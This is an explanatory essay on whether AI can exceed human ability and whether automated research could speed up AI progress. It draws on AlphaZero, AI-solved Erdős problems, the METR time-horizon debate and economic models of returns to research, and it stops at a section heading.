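In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had first studied human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and within three days it could win 100 games out of 100 against the version that had played Lee. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, cites the two programs as direct evidence that students can exceed their masters.

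So human ability is not a general limit on machine learning. Whether AI can also exceed people at research depends on how much research has in common with Go.

### How self-play works

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and its Japanese relative, shogi. For any position, its neural network gives each legal move a probability, based on how promising the move looks, and estimates who will win. At first, both the probabilities and the estimate are little better than random.

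The program doesn't simply play the move that the network prefers. It first searches ahead, trying out promising moves and the likely replies, and uses the network to judge the positions that result. If a move that looked good turns out to lose a piece three turns later, the search spends less time on it. The share of the search that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, which is usually better than the network's first guess. The program picks its move from these, carries on in the same way until the game ends, and then adjusts the network to reduce

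$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the network's estimate of it. For each move $a$, $p_a$ is the network's probability and $\pi_a$ is the probability from the search. The first term trains the network to judge positions by who won. The second is the same kind of penalty used to train language models to predict text, except that the example to imitate comes from the search and not from a person. Once the network has learned to guess what the search would have found, the next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to copy.

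Self-play works because the rules of Go determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end. If the program had to judge its own games, it could become more and more confident in a bad strategy. Self-play has also changed how people play. Professionals now often invade a corner in the first few moves, a known tactic that most of them wrongly considered a mistake until they saw AlphaGo's successors use it.

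### Practice with checked answers

Language models already practise in a similar way on problems in mathematics and programming, with a program to check their attempts.

Mathematicians can check an AI's proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, so they do not have to trust the model that wrote it. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about and decide whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Software is harder to check, because a program can pass every test and still fail in a case nobody tested.

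The model also has to succeed occasionally to learn from practice. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries, but if it never solves the problem, training has nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore need problems just beyond what the model can already do, and the model may be unable to make a discovery that is many steps away until it has mastered the steps in between.

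Genewein and colleagues describe a version of this that is closer to AlphaZero. A model uses extra computation to improve its answers, and developers then train the next model to produce the improved answers directly. But they also say that extra computation stops improving current models' answers fairly quickly. In Go, by contrast, the search kept finding better moves until the program was far beyond any human player.

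Most research has no automatic way to check answers, as Lean does for proofs and the final score does for Go. Learning from checked answers is therefore a good reason to expect superhuman ability in proofs and well-specified programs, but a weaker reason to expect it in choosing what to work on.

### Making data better than people can

The research organisation Forethought has replied in detail to the worry that AI will run out of good examples to learn from. It uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best training data that developers can easily get from experts or their work. Below that ceiling, developers can filter out bad text or pay for good demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models. To go beyond the ceiling, AI has to make the data itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a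 long time and using the result to train its successor.

Forethought argues that the lack of human data will slow progress but won't stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build training tasks that they could not do themselves. Forethought also argues that progress could still accelerate, because the lack of data would make every later step harder by about the same factor. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from the human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both steps take 50% longer, they last six months and a month and a half, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

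This conclusion assumes that the handicap stays the same, but Forethought offers no measurements to show that it does. In Chan and colleagues' equation for AI progress, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If good data became harder to make at every step, and this alone made each doubling take about 32% longer than the last, the two effects would cancel and progress would not accelerate. Good data may become harder to make because people can check less of the work as AI moves further beyond them. But AI graders would also improve, so the handicap could shrink instead.

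Forethought suggests gauging the size of the problem by checking whether progress has slowed in the many areas where training data has already come close to the human-quality ceiling. If it has not, the problem is probably small.

AI would also have to learn from its own discoveries. Current models know a lot about the transformer, the neural network design they are built on, because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist yet. A few papers by the AI would not be enough, because models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever takes in. AI could therefore be worse than people at using the methods it invented, even if it matched them at using the methods it inherited. Forethought calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax". It thinks developers could address it by having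 AI write large numbers of worked examples or by making learning more efficient, though it concedes that models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human text.

One reader objects that an accelerating explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI needs about as few examples as people do, because good research judgment has to keep up with new problems, for which there are never many examples. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to make learning more efficient, but admits it is unclear how much more efficiently language models have come to learn so far. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. That estimate applies only once AI has matched human AI researchers, and Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay AI in reaching that level.

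### Predicting a wiser person

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AI could surpass people even if it only learned to imitate them. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he proposed asking a sufficiently good model what a hypothetical person of great insight and ability would do. In his view, a model that predicts human writing well must have learned how thoughts and feelings lead people to act, and it could use this knowledge to predict what someone more capable than anyone in its data would do.

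A model that imitates experts can outperform a typical one. Suppose 60% of experts know the right answer to each question in an exam, though not always the same 60%. A model that always gave the most common answer would get full marks. But it would also repeat any mistake that most experts made, and it would not have produced relativity in 1900, because no majority of physicists believed in it then.

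To go further, the model would have to extrapolate to someone wiser than everyone who has written, and ordinary training on text never tests that extrapolation. The model could probably imitate a great physicist's confidence and style much more easily than it could produce the next theory. Sutskever says only that the extrapolation should work fairly well, not that it could continue indefinitely.

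*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a better argument, based on the fact that text is partly a record of the world. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe carefully recorded the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws behind their motion, which Johannes Kepler later found in the same observations. A model trained on texts from before 1602 would predict the entries in Brahe's journal better if it could work out when Mars would appear to move backwards across the sky. Training would reinforce whatever improved these predictions, including any grasp of laws that Brahe never found.

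However, a model can predict well without finding the right explanation. Ptolemy's system, in which planets moved on circles whose centres moved on other circles, gave useful predictions for more than a thousand years but did not include gravity. According to the supplement itself, language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Brahe's journal shows that human text can contain the evidence for a discovery that no human has made, but not that training on the text will produce the discovery.

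### Proofs that nobody had written

Unsolved mathematical problems provide a more practical test, since no model can have read their solutions. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number could grow only slightly faster than $n$, and mathematicians generally agreed. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows.

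According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the construction used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation". Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result, and a group of four had used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

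This was a real discovery, and other mathematicians could build on it. Like much of the best human mathematics, it was a new combination of known ideas, since algebraic number theory already existed. The discovery is strong evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what people have told it, but it doesn't refute the abstraction barrier, which concerns basic concepts that nobody has yet formed.

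A famous success is little evidence of how often AI can do such things. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tries to measure this with 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website of Erdős problems, chose them from the 652 still open on his site, looking for problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checks that it has proved the right statement.

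Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) introduced the test and reported results for five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Erdős died in 1996, so people had probably failed to solve most of these problems for at least thirty years. A typical professional mathematician with three days to spend on each would be very unlikely to solve even one.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. The two figures are not comparable, because the solutions from outside the test had no common budget and could have taken any number of attempts. Erdős problems also suit AI unusually well. Quanta Magazine notes that most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which are more accessible to language models than other areas of mathematics.

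It can be hard to tell whether a solution is new. On Christmas Day 2025, a Cambridge undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto and a friend succeeded with another problem ten days later, and this time nobody found an earlier proof.

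### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists several claims that would be major advances if correct, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians had not confirmed them.

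OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, which are much less likely to contain errors of logic. People have to check the other results by reading them, which can take months or years for a major result.

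Reports differ on whether the independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted had confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says they had, whereas International Business Times says they described the batch as solving hundreds of open questions but did not endorse the findings. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The prompts matter in judging whether the AI made the discoveries itself, because a prompt can contain the decisive idea.

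It is too early to say whether any of these proofs contains a new concept. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether its ideas are new. Mathematicians quoted by Mint also doubt whether the solutions are clear enough for others to follow and build on. If they aren't, any new concepts would be hard to recognise.

Another of OpenAI's results shows how hard it can be to tell where an idea came from. In September the company announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Scientific American, the proof used a method similar to one that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been pursuing. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied the rumours about the proof's origins and said the model had solved a related problem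 independently and by entirely different means. Even if Bubeck is right, people already had the main approach to the full problem, so the proof is not a good example of an idea that was beyond them.

### A disputed enzyme

Biology has produced a similar dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the genes of viruses. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most interesting. Beside the gene for one unusual enzyme, an agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern that resembles the one in CRISPR, the microbial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing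 tool.

Nobody yet knows what the viral system does, and Anthropic had not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary, because they do not demonstrate gene editing.

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it for coding and writing. He worried that Anthropic might have trained later models on them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies training Claude on any user transcripts and says its biologists have no access to them.

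If Anthropic is right, Claude found in less than a day something that experts had found earlier with much more work. That would be very useful, but it would not require a new concept, because biologists already knew from CRISPR that repeats beside an unusual gene can be important. The agents recognised another case in more data than people could read.

### Models that have read only old texts

Researchers could test the abstraction barrier directly with models like talkie, which was trained only on text from before 1931, but these models are still much too weak.

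A model limited to pre-1931 knowledge may never be as strong as the best modern ones. People wrote only so much before 1931, and adding text generated by modern models risks introducing later ideas. If the model failed to find a later idea, that failure would therefore remain hard to interpret.

Researchers can get around the shortage of old text by testing current models on ideas that appeared after their training. Epoch AI's test already does this for proofs. The latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it has evaluated is June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. Owen and Bye's test with an unseen training technique did something similar for AI research. The same approach could work for concepts if researchers waited until scientists introduced an important new one, then gave older models the evidence available beforehand.

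### Whether AI slows down near the human level

AI progress in games did not slow down as programs approached the level of the best humans, as it should have if human examples set a ceiling. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from the level of ordinary tournament players in the late 1960s to beating the world champion in 1997, and they kept improving. By 2006 a program on an ordinary computer could beat the champion too. Go programs went from strong amateur play to beating Lee in a few years and were far ahead of everyone a year later. However, these games all have clear results, so they cannot show what happens where progress depends on human judgment.

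The best-known measure for practical work is METR's time horizon. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, which means it completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about that long. METR has found that the horizons of leading models have grown exponentially since 2019.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that an S-curve fits the same data at least as well. They used 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found that growth had stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon and they fitted the horizon itself. Fitting the horizon itself gives much more weight to the few longest horizons. They also say they do not intend a rigorous forecast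 and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

Later models have exceeded the S-curve's ceiling. Such a curve is at half its ceiling when growth stops accelerating, which this one placed in June 2025, so it implied that horizons would never more than double from their level that month. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of less than four hours, so the ceiling was below eight hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

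Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model that is harder to dismiss. In it, the abilities of the basic language model and the gains from training it to reason follow separate S-curves, which are multiplied together. They put the midpoint of the first curve in November 2024 and that of the second in June 2026. Progress could therefore stay fast for a while and then level off unless developers found another method. METR's horizons can't yet test this, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the leading score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, without an obvious slowdown.

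Equal growth in the time horizon does not always mean equal growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The similar difficulty of the shorter tasks therefore does not explain the rapid growth of recent horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

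Time horizons have a more basic limitation as a test of whether AI can go beyond human ability. METR usually measures a task's length by timing people who complete it, and uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without enough valid times. A task that no human could do would have no human completion time, so longer horizons show AI doing more of what people can do but cannot show it doing what people can't.

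### What would settle the matter

The clearest evidence against the abstraction barrier would be a model forming, without help, a basic concept it had never encountered. Researchers would have to be able to inspect the training data, and the prompts could not hint at the answer. The model would have to define the concept precisely and use it to make predictions or proofs that independent researchers could check. The concept should also help with problems that played no part in its discovery, since an idea that works only once may be just a clever trick.

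Hassabis suggested an ideal test, which is whether a model with a 1911 knowledge cutoff could find general relativity. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. If the model proposed that mass curves spacetime, and calculated the extra 43 arcseconds per century, it would be very hard to argue that AI can only recombine human concepts. A current model could provide equally good evidence by introducing a mathematical definition that people then adopted and used to solve their own problems.

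No single failure could prove that the abstraction barrier exists, because the model might have been too weak or the problem too hard. Repeated failures by much stronger models would be more convincing. If AI kept solving famous problems for another ten years, but people supplied every new basic concept in the solutions, the barrier would be a good explanation.

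## Can automated research outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas?

AI could increase the supply of researchers enormously, but each new idea may also take more research than the last. Economists usually compare these two effects with an equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $R$ is the amount of research effort, and the left-hand side is how fast technology improves. The constant $\delta$ only sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them make the same discoveries.

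The other exponent, $\beta$, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0, a fixed number of researchers can improve technology by the same percentage every year. If $\beta$ is 1, they add the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. If $\beta$ is above 1, the amount they add also shrinks each year.

### Why growth in research effort matters more than its size

Dividing both sides of the equation by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology, $g_A = \delta R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This rate stays constant only if $R^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ grow equally fast. If research effort grows at the rate $g_R$, technology must therefore grow in the long run at

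$$g_A = \frac{\lambda\, g_R}{\beta}$$

This formula does not include the size of the research workforce. If the number of researchers, human or AI, stops growing, progress slows.

This describes the one-time gain from handing research over to AI more exactly. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, $\beta$ is 3 and research effort grows by 3% a year, so technology improves by 1% a year. AI then multiplies research effort by ten, after which effort stops growing. Technology at first improves by 10% a year, but the rate falls back to 1% after 30 years and keeps falling. A world without AI, in which research effort kept growing by 3% a year, would still need about 120 years to catch up.

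A shrinking workforce would slow progress much more. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones showed that if the population falls at a constant rate, technology can level off completely, because people will only do a finite amount of research. In the example, if human research effort began to shrink by 0.5% a year and AI did not replace it, technology would never quite reach twice its present level. This is one of the few ways to get a plateau from the equation. AI researchers would remove the problem because their number depends on computers, not birth rates.

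### How quickly ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that $\beta$ is above zero. It divides the rate of improvement in a field by the number of researchers working on it. Across the American economy, research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has not risen. Growth per unit of research effort has therefore halved about every 13 years.

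Bloom and colleagues also estimate that sustaining Moore's law now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, which is about four doublings. Over those 40 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or 20 times, so each doubling of research effort brought nearly five doublings in transistors. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives similar figures for the cost of computation. That cost halved about seven times for every doubling of cumulative research spending, while for AI chips between 2006 and 2022 it halved about five times per doubling. Both figures may be somewhat too high. For the whole economy, with $\beta$ at about 3, each doubling of research effort brings only a third of a doubling in productivity.

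Ideas can therefore get much harder to find in a field that is still improving very quickly. The key measure is how much progress each doubling of research effort brings, which differs more than tenfold between computer chips and the economy as a whole.

In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues dispute the usual reading of the economy-wide numbers. They linked American firms to their patents over more than four decades and found that researchers' patent output had risen, while the relation between a firm's patents and its growth had stayed fairly stable. The decline was in growth unrelated to patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a firm can file more of them without having better ideas. But if Fort and colleagues are right, the difficulty of research has increased less than Bloom's figures suggest. AI would then have less difficulty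 to overcome, but its ideas might also do less for the economy, because growth had not slowed for lack of ideas.

### Returns to research in AI

When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to research, $r$, the number of times the supply of automated research doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When AI does all the research and $A$ is the efficiency of its software, $r$ is $\lambda/\beta$. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, keeps the same pace if $r$ is 1, and slows down if $r$ is below 1.

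Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI takes over, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, adds an estimate to several published ones:

| Evidence | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
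| Tadepalli's combination of four measures | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models, the most relevant kind of AI here, excludes a slowdown. However, all of these estimates cover periods when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger experiments.

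Forethought tries to correct for this. It starts from estimates like those in the table and raises them for two reasons. Improvements made after the main stage of training, such as better prompts and tools, multiply the gains from better training, which might double $r$. New abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. Forethought's best guess after these corrections is between 1 and 4. It lowers this to between about 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing, because researchers could no longer run more or larger experiments each year just by buying more chips. These corrections are judgments, and any one of them is big enough to decide whether progress speeds up or slows down.

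### Tadepalli's two conditions

The simplest models treat a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model divides research into many tasks. What he calls capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, $\alpha$. Efficiency, $\nu$, is how much AI gets done on them with a given amount of computing power. Both depend on the level of AI technology:

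$$1-\alpha = A^{-\mu} \qquad\qquad \nu = cA^{\eta}$$

As AI improves, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks at a speed set by $\mu$, and efficiency grows at a speed set by $\eta$. With fixed hardware and human staff, a software intelligence explosion then requires both

$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

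If only AI's efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit total research effort. For example, if AI can do 90% of the tasks and $\sigma$ is 0.61, Tadepalli's preferred value, total effort can never exceed about 370 times what the human staff could do alone, no matter how efficient AI becomes. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same computers have to do all of them. The number of AI researchers doesn't grow, so the rising difficulty of new ideas eventually slows research.

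Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies has grown nearly 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms is $0.92/0.86 = 1.07$. An estimate 7% lower would fall just below 1 and reverse the conclusion.

The estimate of efficiency growth is a weighted average of four very different numbers. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. This measure alone would give an $r$ of about 1.36. The estimate at the other extreme covers only training improvements that help small and large models equally. It is just 2.6-fold over eleven years, which alone would give an $r$ of about 0.1. Leaving it out of the average would raise $r$ to about 1.26.

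The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Tadepalli measures it by staff alone, but mentions an alternative that also counts computing power for experiments. By that measure, research effort would have grown faster, and $r$ would fall to 0.8. Even then, the model would not account for a shortage of computing power for experiments.

### How many tasks AI could take over

There is no public list of the AI research tasks a model can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He uses the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how research work is split between short and long tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

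METR's time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software. The resulting estimate of returns for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The point estimate is well above 1, but it depends on how much work long tasks make up, and the estimate of that amount depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The returns fall to about 1.4 if long tasks make up as much work as the data above one hour suggest, or if tasks cannot substitute for one another at all. If both are true, the returns fall to about 0.5.

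METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. They have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and they need little outside context. A model that can do eight-hour tasks of this kind may still fail at an untidy task that takes a researcher an afternoon.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for these uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, producing an explosion. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough but did not become efficient quickly enough. The 49% figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion.

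If AI could already do every research task, the second condition would no longer matter, because no tasks would be left that only people could do. The relevant figure is then probably the one for efficiency alone, where returns were above 1 in 56% of the simulations. Tadepalli does not apply his model to this case, because the model assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks.

### How strong the feedback is now

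Tom Cunningham and eight other economists study the feedback before full automation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether a better model speeds up research enough to make the next improvement at least as large. In their calculation, progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of AI on research} \times \text{effect of algorithms on AI} > 1$$

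They set the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5, meaning that making algorithms ten times as efficient raises a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by about 15 points. The remaining factor therefore has to be at least $1/6.5$, or 15%, so each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

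Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the first coding agents came out. That would make the feedback about 60% as strong as it needs to be, though they add that it seems to be getting stronger.

This conclusion is no firmer than Tadepalli's. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, who may overestimate their gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. At the faster rate, if nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this growth would lower the return to research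 and raise the threshold.

Two of the economists work at METR. In a note published by METR (2026), they call the calculation a very loose first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might end an acceleration early, and they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### What different values of $r$ would mean

A small difference in $r$ can decide whether a simulation counts as an explosion, but it may make little difference to what happens. Suppose AI has taken over all AI research, hardware stays fixed, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. If extra researchers never duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes

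$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long. The table shows the results for the low, central and high estimates of efficiency returns in Tadepalli's simulations, along with three other values.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold improvement | Time to a 1,024-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.33 times | 4.3 years | about 300 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 10 months | 4.5 years |
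| 0.95 | 1.04 times | 5.4 months | 12 months |
| 1 | the same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.07 | 0.96 times | 4.6 months | 8.2 months |
| 2.52 | 0.66 times | 2.6 months | 2.9 months |

If $r$ is 0.95, progress slows down, yet software would still become a thousand times as efficient in about a year. An $r$ of 1.07 technically produces an explosion, but the thousandfold improvement would arrive only about four months sooner. Real progress would probably be slower in every row, because the calculation leaves out the time needed to run experiments and train each new model.

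Under the lowest estimate, progress would start fast and then slow sharply. The sixth doubling would take nearly six years and the tenth about 170. Progress would never stop completely, and Tadepalli proves that technology in his model keeps growing without limit even when $r$ is below 1. But by the tenth doubling software would be improving by only about 0.4% a year, which most people would reasonably call a plateau. That plateau would still be above the human level, at more than 500 times the original efficiency.

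It would also require hardware to stop growing. If computing power keeps growing at a rate $n$, the research equation implies that software eventually improves at the rate

$$g_A = \frac{r}{1-r}\,n$$

as long as $r$ is below 1. With $r$ at 0.45, software grows 0.82 times as fast as hardware. By Genewein and colleagues' estimate, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year. If that continued, an AI company with a fixed budget could still double the efficiency of its software about every two years.

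Companies are also unlikely to keep their budgets fixed, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this feedback is already happening within individual companies, even though AI has had little effect on the wider economy so far.

### Where a ceiling could come from

Technological progress would therefore level off permanently only if research effort shrank or $r$ fell towards zero as technology approached a limit, since a low but constant $r$ would not be enough.

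*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the second possibility. It compares how much each improvement in AI speeds up later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement. The ratio works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is above 1, a small gain leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effect dies out.

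In Burtsev's model with a finite limit, research gets harder without bound as AI approaches the limit, so the ratio must fall below 1 before AI gets there. With his illustrative values, a ratio that started at 2.5 would fall to 1 after AI had covered 60% of the distance to the limit, if the benefit of each improvement to later research stayed constant. AI would keep improving after that, but more and more slowly.

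Like the top of an S-curve, Burtsev's limit applies to one way of building AI, and a new design could move it. His model shows that runaway progress can end in a plateau, but it contains no evidence about where the limit is. An earlier rough estimate was that software could improve about $10^{12}$-fold, which is 40 doublings. If that is close, the first ten doublings in the table would not come near the ceiling.

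Progress could also level off at a lower point if AI were good at improving only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI eliminates almost all the computing power needed for one but cannot improve the other, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

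Spurts are most likely where results are easy to check, such as in making models faster to run. Finding a better basic design for a model is harder, because researchers have to train large models to find out whether the design works. The spurt would continue if AI also learned to find better designs.

Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might not speed up other technology as much. AI could quickly get better at the skills it uses to improve algorithms, while its other useful abilities were held back by a lack of data that better algorithms do not supply. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration might still extend to mathematics and much of programming, where results are also easy to check.

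### Whether shrinking test gains show diminishing returns

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that AI research already faces steeply diminishing returns. His evidence is that the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, rose by 16.1 percentage points in 2021 but only 3.6 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, by his figures, annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

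But nobody can score more than 100% on MMLU. Suppose AI halves its error rate every year, starting from 40%. Its score rises by 20 points in the first year, 10 in the second and 5 in the third, even though the proportional improvement is the same each year. Once the best models score about 90%, a gain of 16 points is impossible however good the research is. Some of the test's official answers are also wrong, so even a perfect model would score below 100%.

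Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has no such ceiling, and its leading score has shown no obvious slowdown.

The spending figures are weak evidence as well. El Louadi takes them mostly from PitchBook and CB Insights, which track investment in companies, and that money pays for much more than research. He is probably right that each improvement now costs more than the last, but the models that allow for an explosion assume this too.

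El Louadi has a better argument when he points out that by November 2025 no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement without human direction. That is still true, but it was to be expected while people did most of the research, so it is weak evidence about what would happen once they no longer did.

### Acceleration inside AI companies

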